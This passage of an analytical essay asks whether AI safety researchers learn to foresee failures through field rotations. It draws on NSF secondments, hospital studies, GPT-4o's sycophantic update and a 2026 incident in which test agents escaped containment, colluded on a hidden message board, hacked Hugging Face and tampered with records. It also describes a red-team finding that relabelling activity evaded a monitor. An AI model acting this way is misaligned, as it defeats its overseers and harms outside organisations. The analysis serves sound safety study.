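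Resentment is one possible reason, according to the summary. A researcher on an agreed rotation has not left for a rival, so colleagues should have less to resent, and passing a ball is very different from sharing knowledge. Still, the result undermines the assumption that old colleagues will automatically welcome someone back. Among safety researchers, those who had to cover six months of someone else's work may be the least eager to hear what that person learned.

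### Professors on loan to a funding agency

The best field evidence comes from university scientists who spent time at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in all the nonmedical sciences. Since 1970 the agency has borrowed academics, known as rotators, to run its reviews of grant proposals. They usually stay for one or two years and then return to their universities, an arrangement called a secondment. In 2016 they made up 28% of the agency's scientific staff.

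Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, in *Learning by Seconding*, asked whether rotators' colleagues won more NSF money after the rotators came home. They looked only at colleagues who had received nothing from the agency in the five years before the rotator left. They matched these scientists with others in departments that had no returning rotator, based on field, department size and how often their work was cited. The most tightly matched sample contained 431 scientists.

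The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes effects common to both, such as a general rise in research funding. Everyone here started from zero, so each group's change equals the amount it raised. In the five years after the rotator's return, colleagues in the rotators' departments raised an average of $201,505 from the NSF and the comparison scientists raised $69,169, a difference of $132,336. After adjusting for other characteristics, such as seniority and publications, Kolympiris and colleagues estimated the difference at $138,367.

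That is a large effect, about twice the total the comparison group raised. It appeared mainly in the second and third years after the rotators returned, which matches when they said in interviews that they had helped with applications.

The gain also varied in ways that fit the idea of boundary spanning. It grew by around $13,000 for each extra year the rotator had worked in the department, and it was larger for colleagues who worked on similar topics and when the rotator stayed longer at the NSF. So rotators helped most when they had strong ties to their department and had spent enough time at the NSF to learn from it.

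*The Value of Insiders as Mentors* (Hoenen and Kolympiris, 2020) found a similar benefit for newly appointed assistant professors, whose research funds rose materially within two years of a rotator's return. Both studies cover the same programme, so together they are weaker evidence than two studies of different programmes would be.

### Knowledge or favouritism?

An obvious suspicion is that the agency was being kind to its former employees' friends. Kolympiris and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways:

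- They compared the old and new colleagues of rotators who had changed universities after their time at the NSF, and found no evidence of lobbying or bias.
- Colleagues with an established record of NSF funding, whom favouritism should also have helped, did not gain.
- Research funded by the colleagues' 2009 grants produced about as many publications and citations as research funded by other scientists' grants, so the agency did not seem to be lowering its standards.
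- No rotator had submitted a successful joint proposal with the colleagues in the sample, or written a paper with them.

In interviews, rotators said they had told colleagues about unfamiliar funding programmes, helped them frame proposals for reviewers, and explained the agency's procedures. One recalled coming back "knowing how funding decisions were made". The researchers also interviewed ten colleagues who had no earlier NSF funding. The interviewers did not mention the rotator, but six of the ten named the rotator as a source of valuable help. All five colleagues with earlier funding said they had received no substantial help because they did not need it.

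Together, these checks make knowledge transfer the more likely explanation. They could still have missed a subtle bias, because a small sample may not reveal a real difference.

The rotators' colleagues raised almost three times as much as the comparison group, so they must have won more grants, larger ones, or both, but it is unclear which. Kolympiris and colleagues report that rotators had no detectable effect on the number of grants, and that the grants in their sample were no larger than the NSF's grants in general. Most likely, either the sample was too small to reveal an increase in number, or the comparison scientists' grants were smaller than the NSF's average. The researchers could not check directly whether the rotators' colleagues wrote better proposals, because the NSF does not release data on individuals' rejected applications.

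The estimate may also be less precise than it looks. A rotator can affect a whole department, and the study had data on only 37 departments that had a rotator. Scientists who share a rotator are not independent cases, but the clustering check that Kolympiris and colleagues describe groups the results by scientist instead of by department.

The study's main sample cannot support its conclusion that lighter forms of contact, such as sitting on a committee, bring fewer benefits than a secondment. Kolympiris et al. infer this because many rotators had already served on NSF review panels, yet the rotators' colleagues gained only after the secondment. But the main sample contains only people who won no NSF money in the five years before the secondment, so it could not have shown an earlier gain. It is still unclear whether a researcher could learn enough from a weekly meeting with incident responders.

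### From grants to failures

The NSF study measured grants won, not failures foreseen. This matters for more than the obvious reason.

Rotators learned how a funding agency makes decisions because they helped make them. Their advice probably stayed useful for years, since the agency's procedures change slowly. Knowledge of how AI systems fail may go out of date much faster, because AI companies release new models every few months. The rotators' colleagues gained most in the second and third years. A safety researcher who took that long to pass on what they had learned about one model might be describing a product that no longer exists. Lessons about how people use AI systems, such as the clerk's habit of pasting summaries without reading them, should last longer than lessons about a particular model's quirks.

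Grant applicants also want help and know whom to ask. A scientist whose proposal has just been rejected has an obvious reason to consult the rotator, but someone planning a safety test may not know that a colleague has seen the failure the test will miss. Grant applicants can also act on advice without anyone else's agreement, while the groups in Gruenfeld's experiment had to agree on what went into an essay. This may partly explain why rotators helped their colleagues so much and Gruenfeld's travellers lost influence. If so, a safety researcher may have more success changing a colleague's experiment than changing the team's priorities.

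Winning a grant is also partly a contest, because a grant to one scientist may leave less money for others if the NSF's budget is fixed. The rotators' colleagues could therefore have become better at competing without doing better science. Their funded work had publication and citation counts similar to other people's, which gives no sign that it was either worse or better. Warnings about AI failures don't have this problem, because one team can predict a failure accurately without making it harder for another team to do so.

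The study judged the secondment by what happened to the colleagues who stayed behind, and AI safety research could usefully do the same. The equivalent would be to score the predictions of researchers who had never left the laboratory but had worked with someone who had.

### What the contact is for

In *Bridging the Boundary*, Ancona and Caldwell (1992) studied 45 new-product teams at five technology companies and found that the purpose of a team's outside contacts mattered more than their frequency. Teams tended to perform better when they acted as ambassadors, seeking support and resources from senior managers, or when they coordinated their work with departments such as manufacturing. Teams that did a lot of scouting, which meant gathering general information about markets and technology, tended to perform worse.

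A rotation with no particular task is a form of scouting, in which the researcher spends time at the support desk hoping to notice something interesting. Ancona and Caldwell's results suggest it would be better to give the researcher a job that both teams need done, such as turning last quarter's incidents into tests for the next model. The two teams would then have a reason to keep talking after the rotation ended.

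This evidence has limits. Teams may scout more because they are already in trouble, which would make scouting look harmful when it is only a symptom. The outcome measured was also success at product development, where a team must eventually stop scouting and build something. Anticipating failures has no such point, and a scout may find a failure that nobody knew to look for. A sensible compromise would be to give the researcher a specific task and leave perhaps a day a week free for exploring.

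Under Google's Mission Control programme, developers who normally build products join a site reliability team for about six months. They help keep Google's services running, which includes handling live problems. Those who go back to product development should better understand how software fails once people depend on it.

This is close to the kind of rotation that an AI company might offer its safety researchers. The programme's existence shows that a large company finds such a rotation practical, but Google does not appear to have published any measurement of its effects. Comparing outages in services built by returning developers with those in services built by their colleagues would be better evidence of the effects, though the developers who volunteer may already be more careful.

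### Arranging a useful return

This research suggests some conditions for a rotation that helps the people who stay behind, although none of the studies tested them all together.

The researcher has to return to the home group, but one who enjoys incident response may want to keep doing it, and one who has become more employable may leave the company. The NSF results also suggest sending people with long service and close ties to their colleagues. If a manager instead lends out the person the team will miss least, the team may later ignore that person's advice.

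The teams should see themselves as part of the same effort. Sharing an employer may not be enough if researchers regard responders as firefighters and responders regard researchers as academics. An embedded evaluator, who comes from outside the company, may have to work harder for acceptance. Returning researchers may also be better received if they say "we have been testing the wrong thing" instead of "you don't understand how customers work," which makes them sound like visitors from the other team. However, Kane and Rink tested this kind of wording with newcomers, not returning members.

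Findings spread more easily when colleagues can check them. The researcher could bring back a test in which the current model deletes a protected file in 3 of 50 attempts, instead of reporting that agents are careless with permissions. But the team may then hear only about failures that fit into a test. For tacit knowledge, a half-day visit to the customer may convince colleagues better than a presentation, because they would see for themselves that the clerk pastes the summary.

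Passing on knowledge also takes time, and a returning researcher usually faces six months of neglected work. Because lessons about AI models may expire quickly, the researcher should start sharing them during the rotation. Spending one day a week with the safety team would take up a fifth of a six-month placement, or about 26 working days, but it would maintain the researcher's ties to the team and let colleagues ask questions while the researcher could still find the answers.

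A company could test whether any of this helps by randomly choosing which safety teams send someone on rotation, then comparing the failures that the remaining members of each team predict. In this version of the randomised trial, the influence of conversations between colleagues would be the effect being measured instead of a source of error. The NSF study had 37 departments with a rotator and still left doubts about its precision. Few AI companies are likely to have that many safety teams, so several companies would have to run the trial together.

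## Whether organisations act on what people close to the work notice

A safety team can learn about a problem from a colleague returning from the field and still lack the power to delay a release. Someone with authority has to take the warning seriously and spend time or money on it. One way to make that more likely is to send decision-makers into the field too, so that they see the problems themselves. Hospitals have tried this, and researchers have tested it in a randomised experiment.

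### Sending managers to the wards

In management by walking around, senior managers watch people work, ask what gets in their way and help fix it. The practice began at Hewlett-Packard, and Toyota has a similar one. Citing von Hippel among others, *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) gives the usual argument that a manager who sees a problem where it occurs should understand it better and be more motivated to solve it.

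To test this, Tucker and Singer picked 92 American hospitals at random for a survey, then picked 24 of those to run an 18-month programme starting in January 2005. The other 68 served as controls. Senior managers, such as the chief executive and the chief nurse, visited a work area for between 30 minutes and two hours, and each watched a different person or process. In half the areas, they also held a meeting where staff could talk about safety. Managers and staff then decided which problems to tackle and who would be responsible. Each round took about three months before the managers moved to another area.

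Four of the 24 hospitals in the programme dropped out. One closed, one was bought by another company, and two lost many of their senior managers. Twenty of the control hospitals did not complete the second survey. The main analysis compares 56 work areas in the programme with 138 in 48 control hospitals.

The paper's abstract gives the number of participating hospitals as 19, while the press release, Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm* (2014), gives 20. Both figures can be right. Twenty hospitals finished the programme in 58 work areas, but two areas lacked a measure of financial stress that the analysis needed. That measure describes a whole hospital, so the two areas probably belonged to the same one, which would leave 19 hospitals and 56 areas in the analysis.

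The programme seems to have made things slightly worse. Nurses rated, on a five-point scale, whether quality and safety were improving. Their average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the programme's work areas and stayed at 3.8 in the control areas. After adjusting for hospital size, starting level and other factors, Tucker and Singer estimated the effect at −0.17 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to just below zero, so the harm may have been trivial, but a benefit on this measure is unlikely.

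However, the study relied on nurses' perceptions, because the hospitals would not share their records of safety incidents. After helping to list an average of 19 problems in their own work area, nurses may think worse of it even if it is getting safer. A safety officer at one hospital described something like this, saying that the programme "heighten[ed] the awareness" of staff, who then resented it when nothing changed. Tucker and Singer emphasise the resentment, since managers had raised hopes by asking for ideas but acted on only about 11 of the 19 problems. The survey results fit either explanation. Tucker and Singer also cite an earlier study of a similar programme that had clinical data and found no link with patients' outcomes, so there is no sign of a benefit that the nurses missed.

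### What the better wards did

Results varied a lot between work areas. One of the most improved was a ward where two nurses could not prepare medicines at the same time because the room was too small. The chief operating officer considered this a minor problem until watching the nurses try. Managers and staff then moved the work to a larger room. In one emergency department, staff complained about long waits for laboratory results, and the manager spent the entire safety meeting asking them to rank the problems. The department solved none of them, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

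Consistent with these stories, ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, and where senior managers took responsibility for a larger share of the problems. Solving more of the most serious problems, measured by severity times frequency, made no detectable difference to ratings. More visits did not improve ratings either, and may have lowered them slightly.

The paper overstates the size of both benefits. It treats a rise of one standard deviation in the share of easy problems, or 27 percentage points, as worth a full point on the nurses' scale. But the regression coefficient of 1.00 is for a change from no easy problems to only easy problems, so a rise of 27 percentage points corresponds to about 0.27 points. The same correction reduces the benefit of senior managers' responsibility from 0.79 points to about 0.18.

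These patterns are also less certain than the main result, because Tucker and Singer did not assign the approaches at random. Well-run wards may have been better at finding and solving easy problems. The comparison of easy and serious problems rests on 24 work areas in eight hospitals. Those areas solved an average of 88% of their most serious problems, which leaves little variation for testing whether solving them helps.

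An AI company should be careful about copying the preference for easy problems. Nurses quickly notice a new medication room, so that kind of fix improves the results of a survey of nurses, but they are less likely to notice that a rare and deadly mistake has become rarer. Tucker and Singer reasonably point out that large accidents often result from several small problems at once, which is a reason to fix small ones. It would not justify fixing a chatbot's irritating habits while an agent still has permission to delete customers' databases.

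The finding about capacity probably carries over better. Suppose a safety team receives 19 warnings a quarter and can deal with 11, as the average work area in the study did over the programme. Two researchers return from rotation with another ten. The team can still deal with only 11, so the rotation makes the product safer only if some of the new warnings are more important than the ones they displace. If the researchers' colleagues on the support desk see ten more reports left waiting, they may stop reporting problems. A company in this position would do better to hire an engineer who can fix the problems than to send a third researcher into the field.

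### Fixing the symptom

Many problems never reach a manager because the people who meet them work around them. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) examined how nurses do this. According to Psych Safety's summary of the same title, the researchers watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures, or about one every 74 minutes. Of these, 14% were errors, and the rest were obstacles such as missing supplies, broken equipment or wrong information. The researchers had chosen eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor staff are unlikely to explain the failures.

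Tucker and Edmondson call the usual response first-order problem solving. A nurse whose ward has run out of thermometers might borrow one from the ward next door and carry on. Second-order problem solving would also mean telling someone who could stop the thermometers from running out. According to PSQH's *ISMP*, an article about quick fixes in healthcare, only about 7% of responses went that far, and those only mentioned the problem. There was only one instance in which someone changed the system to make the problem less likely to recur. Nurses who reported every small failure also risked being seen as complainers.

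The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that the most experienced nurses were especially good at working around problems, and went back to their patients feeling satisfied. Front-line experience may therefore not produce warnings, because when staff cope well with failures, nobody else learns of them.

It would be unfair to blame the nurses for the quick fixes. Their average task took two minutes, while documenting a problem and helping to address its cause could take seven, according to the Harvard Gazette. At one failure every 74 minutes, a nurse would meet six or seven in an eight-hour shift, and spending seven minutes on each would take about 45 minutes. Nurses were already working 45 minutes of unpaid overtime. *Managing routine exceptions* (2002), which draws on the same observations, also attributes the quick fixes to the way hospitals design nurses' work.

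A support engineer with a long queue of tickets is in much the same position. When an agent falsely reports that it has run a test, sending the customer a standard reply is quicker than persuading another team to investigate. A safety researcher on rotation could have an advantage over permanent staff, because finding causes is a researcher's job and their home team will still want to hear about them. The advantage disappears if the support manager gives the researcher a full load of tickets and judges them by how many they close. A company that wants warnings from a rotation should therefore give the researcher fewer tickets than everyone else, even if this annoys the other engineers.

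### An update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, even though people close to the update were uneasy about it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began a full withdrawal three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its checks.

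OpenAI had run automated tests and given the update to a small number of users. Experienced staff had also talked to the model, which people at the company call a vibe check. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test results and the users' response.

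The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's failure to act on its testers' warning the biggest mistake in the affair, and OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong call. But the warning was vague. None of the hands-on testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. If anticipating a failure means naming it before it appears in use, the testers did not anticipate this one. Had one of them said "it agrees with everything", the company could have checked in an afternoon by showing the model a terrible business plan and seeing whether it praised the idea.

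Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much weight the testers' unease deserved, because the company hasn't said how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of these and about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only 4 of the 23 updates that worried them, or 17%, would then have a serious fault. Most managers would think it excessive to withhold all 23. Spending two more days on each to find out what is bothering the testers would be easy to justify, since an update to ChatGPT reaches so many people at once.

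Evidence from real use also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thinks this probably made the model more agreeable, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The trial with users had the same weakness, since it measured whether people liked the model, and people may like a model that flatters them. A company can therefore collect a lot of information from users and still miss a failure that users enjoy.

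OpenAI also says it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and was not a main focus for the company. This change is the best argument in this case for contact with users, because flattery matters much more when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage than when they are choosing a font. A researcher who had spent the winter dealing with users might have noticed the change, but so might an analyst with access to the logs.

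The testers in this case had learned something from using the model, but too little to say what was wrong, and the company then failed to act on what they did say. Knowledge also failed to move from research into release decisions, which is the opposite direction from the one that rotations are meant to help with. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made any of this part of its pre-release checks, so the people deciding about the release had no test for sycophancy.

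The case provides little evidence about whether rotations work. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who knew its rules for model behaviour thoroughly, but does not say that any of them were safety researchers who had returned from a deployment-facing role. A researcher with that background might have recognised the problem or been as vague as the testers were.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a forum post, objects that the company tests only for particular failures, and calls for a large brainstorming session about what else might soon go wrong. This criticism is more fundamental than Willison's, because a test for sycophancy will not catch the next thing testers find slightly off. The promise to block releases on qualitative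 grounds is more general, but it will be hard to keep when a launch date is near and testers can say only that something feels wrong.

### Eight weeks of missed signals

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report show that people at the company had seen signs of trouble since late May.

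| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
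| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert led to an investigation | Staff began stopping the tests, and connected them to the break-in the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced this on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models.

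This failure happened outside ordinary use. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. But the case still shows what happened to the observations of the incident responders who handled the alerts, and incident response is one of the jobs that might teach a safety researcher to foresee failures.

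OpenAI had at least three chances to investigate before the break-in. On 27 June, responders correctly worked out that agents were using the message board, but they or their on-call colleagues judged that this could continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but they studied the models' behaviour. Staff may have let the activity continue because signs of hacking seem normal during a hacking test, much as eroded O-rings came to seem normal at NASA.

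The clearest failure was in passing knowledge from one group to another. By 5 July, both one team and the responders had seen the message board, the team in May and the responders in June. Yet OpenAI's technical report states that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. They all worked for the same company, but in more than five weeks nobody passed the knowledge to the people who could have put the signs together.

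The leaders did act on what they understood. Their staff took the damaged service offline within hours, closed the known security holes and told the supplier about a flaw in its software. This security work went well beyond a quick fix, but as a response to the models' behaviour it resembled what the nurses did, because it got the tests running again without anyone asking why agents in separate tests were cooperating. The rebuild also cleared the message board as a side effect, but the agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

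Delay also caused a problem that hospitals don't face. An unreported fault in a hospital's supply room stays roughly the same until somebody fixes it, but a model still in training may learn to repeat a behaviour more often if nobody stops it. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype.

### The employees who warned executives

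The missed alerts were mostly a communication problem, but a press report is more critical of OpenAI's management. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed executives months before the incident to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a further passage in which the employees say the company introduced no additional security measures. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

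If this account is accurate, it is the best example in either case of an organisation failing to act on a specific warning. The employees identified a gap that turned out to matter. OpenAI already had a system that read many of its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the tests that led to the break-in. The company says the current version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI also says it used lessons from the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

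The emails still do not show that the employees foresaw the incident. The employees named a missing safeguard, which is more useful than a feeling that something is off, but the published passages do not mention agents cooperating or attacking another company. The newspaper's account also does not explain how the two employees came to be worried. They may have learned of the missing safeguard from responding to incidents, from research or from reading a list of which tests had monitoring.

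Other warnings were much less specific. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who say that staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some came away believing that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The staff feared that outsiders such as foreign governments could obtain OpenAI's secrets, which is a different failure from a model attacking someone else. A warning that security is too lax will fit almost any later breach, so it should count for little as a prediction of a particular one. When OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, some former employees were not surprised, according to Reuters, but people often feel that way once they know what happened.

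### Would experienced security staff have seen it coming?

Some security professionals think that the Hugging Face incident was easy to foresee. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that it was an ordinary operational failure. Security engineers have struggled to contain hostile software for more than 30 years, and have learned to assume that any container will eventually leak, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau thinks that OpenAI did not act on this assumption, and that most mid-sized organisations would recognise similar weaknesses in their own systems.

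This is a serious argument for experience, because people knew long before the incident that containers leak. OpenAI could have acted on this without predicting how its models would get out. Someone who had spent years cleaning up after break-ins might have insisted on better monitoring, even if they could not name any new failure modes. That would have protected Hugging Face better than a long list of predictions that nobody acted on.

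But Horatau published the argument on 31 August, five days after OpenAI's report had set out the full sequence of events, so it may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Even OpenAI's own accounts differ on the early signals. The technical report says that with hindsight some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's summary, published the same day, says they "should have". The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further than either, since an earlier response might still have failed.

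The events of 27 June also count against the idea that experience would have been enough. The responders on duty who looked at that alert diagnosed the activity correctly and let it continue. OpenAI hasn't said how experienced they were, or whether they had the authority to stop an important test at short notice. They may have been too junior or under too much pressure to keep to the schedule, as a defender of field experience could argue. In that case, part of the remedy is to change who has the authority to stop a test, and sending safety researchers to work beside the responders would not do that.

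Knowing whether security experience helps would require comparing the number of break-ins at laboratories or teams that had more of it with the number at those that had less, but no such comparison group exists. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests before release. This could mean that the danger was obvious and several companies ignored it, or that hardly anyone in the industry saw it coming. It is also unclear how many alerts OpenAI's responders closed that summer, and how many of those they were right to close. Misjudging one alert in a thousand would be a much better record than misjudging one in five.

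A company could reduce the effect of hindsight by testing people on old alerts. It would cut off the records of past incidents at the point where somebody had to decide, and mix them with similar alerts that proved harmless. It would then ask security staff, safety researchers and people who have done both jobs which activity they would stop. Everyone in the field has heard about the Hugging Face incident, so the test would have to use incidents that never became public. The test would measure how well people recognise a failure under way, which is easier than predicting a new one, but it would count needless stops as well as missed warnings.

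OpenAI draws a more modest lesson about expertise. It says in its technical report that new kinds of agent behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising them can take people from several specialist teams. On this view, a security engineer would see a weak barrier, an alignment researcher would see agents pursuing something other than their task, and only someone who understood both would see how serious the combination was. This fits the timeline and would favour people who have worked in both fields. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after the fact about a single incident, and a weekly meeting between the two teams might have connected the same clues.

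OpenAI has since changed its rules in ways that rely less on foresight. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. Under the new rules, when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve a restart. These rules will interrupt some harmless research, and their value depends on managers accepting the delay. The two employees who wrote to executives had asked for better monitoring, and the executives reportedly answered that there was no time.

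## How AI laboratories connect safety research with deployment

Lack of time has also changed how Google organises its safety work. In *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, an episode of a Google podcast about keeping services running, Ferreira, a technical lead on Gemini safety, recalls that one team fixed problems in the current model while a separate team did long-term research on future models. Within about two years the teams were working together, because new models arrive so quickly that researchers who once had two years to develop an idea now have a few months.

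### Moving the work instead of the people

At Google, urgent problems go directly to researchers, so the person who sees a failure can also study it without having to pass the lessons to another team. But Ferreira worries that there is no longer enough time for long-term research. The researchers may get better at foreseeing the next model's ordinary failures and worse at foreseeing failures that no deployed system has shown. Barnes, a product manager who works with Ferreira, says Google and DeepMind still have research teams whose job is to think ahead, so research and deployment have evidently not fully merged. Neither Ferreira nor Barnes gives figures on whether combining them has helped people anticipate failures.

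Ferreira and Barnes both think that experience matters. Ferreira says that nobody can predict every way a model will fail, and that people learn what counts as a safety problem through experience and from colleagues. Barnes describes reliability engineers as amazingly good at imagining how things could go wrong, and suggests that they write a few tests for the worst outcomes and run them every time. This directly supports the idea that operational work improves foresight, but it is only an impression, and some of it may be politeness, since Barnes was talking to an audience of reliability engineers.

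Predicting failures also matters more or less depending on how fast a company can repair a model. Ferreira says staff can block the exact wording of an attack very quickly, but the block fails as soon as somebody rephrases the attack. Targeted retraining takes a couple of hours, plus a couple more to deploy the result, while a broader round of extra training takes weeks. If staff can correct a chatbot's silly answer by the evening, the company loses little by failing to predict it. Prediction matters much more when a single failure does lasting harm, as when an agent deletes a database. A company deciding where to send its researchers could therefore choose the product whose failures are hardest to undo, even if another product gets more complaints.

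OpenAI has moved some responsibility for safety closer to the researchers and engineers who develop its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. This doesn't necessarily bring safety work closer to the people who use the models. OpenAI's agent safety researchers have a closer link to deployment because they turn real-world failures into training signals, although they could do much of that work from records. Anthropic advertises threat investigation and security response as specialist jobs, but the advertisements don't show whether other safety researchers ever take a turn at this work.

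### Testing whole products

Researchers at Scale, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that most safety testers examine the wrong thing. They distinguish a model from a product built on it, and both from the wider system, which includes users, such as a student using an educational app, and their surroundings. A model that is harmless in conversation may become dangerous once somebody connects it to a payment service.

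Scale's researchers want red teams to test each product against its own safety requirements, because an answer that would be dangerous from a medical adviser may be fine in a writing tool. They recommend that testers imitate attackers with realistic aims, such as fraud, and hold long conversations, since most attacks take more than one message. They also want testers to check the monitoring by trying to finish a harmful task without setting off an alert.

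This is a claim by practitioners about where to look for faults, and Scale's summary doesn't count the faults that testers of whole products found and testers of bare models missed. Scale may also gain business if companies accept the argument. Still, the claim fits Nielsen's finding that specialists who knew telephone systems noticed faults that other usability specialists overlooked. Testers don't necessarily need a job in the field, because they can work from the laboratory if a company can build a realistic copy of a customer's set-up. The case for going in person is strongest where nobody can make a good copy, which is often true of a company's own internal systems.

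### Outsiders with a desk inside

Outside testers have long had some access to unreleased models. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent testing of early versions since GPT-4. These testers usually connect remotely and see little of the company itself. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to that of its staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that nuclear power, banking and meat production already have inspectors on site.

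This reverses the usual rotation, since the visitor belongs to another organisation and takes the lessons back there. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn. It argues for using outsiders because they can specialise in one kind of failure and study it at several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that outsiders bring fresh perspectives. Outsiders have also had less time to get used to warning signs.

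In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking it and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. For example, one monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's activity a different label, so it escaped monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

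This case comes closer than the other AI company cases described so far to showing that contact with a working system helps someone anticipate failures. The evaluator named a specific fault, and Charnock and colleagues mention no earlier harm from it. The case also supports Scale's view, because the fault lay in how two parts of a system fitted together, and a test of the model alone would have missed it. But this was a single visit with no comparison, and one of Anthropic's engineers might have found the same fault if given three free weeks to look for it.

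The visit also shows that evaluators' findings depend heavily on what they examine. Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which models under test had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and entered other organisations' systems. METR's employee had examined monitors, not the barriers around tests. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has covered such barriers and permissions.

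### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited outsiders to study what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to clarify how it had assembled the data, and for two more in mid-August to look at a fuller set of transcripts.

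Cotra has since described being wrong about five aspects of the incident before the investigation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, whereas Cotra had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or perhaps one that had created several helpers. Investigators found more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, though Cotra had thought that press reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be garbled. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas Cotra had assumed they were trying to steal the answers to their test. Cotra also had not expected agents to be so willing to risk their own tasks to help the group, or to try so hard to tamper with records of what they had done.

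The later visits corrected mistakes from the earlier ones. The investigators first thought that a word that appeared often in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during that visit, when they had much more complete data.

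Access corrected well-informed people's beliefs about a past event, which isn't evidence that it improved their forecasting. The correction is still valuable because researchers who are wrong about the last failure will find it harder to foresee the next. Much of it came from transcripts and messages that OpenAI could in principle have shown them elsewhere, though being on site probably made it easier to ask what the data meant and to request more.

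In late August, after the visit, Cotra wrote that leading agents would probably be capable, within six months, of setting up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, meaning copies that keep running without permission. This forecast will be hard to score in early 2027, because agents may have the ability without using it and a successful hidden deployment might go unnoticed. Cotra already expected very fast progress before the visit, so it isn't clear how much the visit changed the forecast. To find out, someone would have had to ask the investigators for predictions before they arrived.

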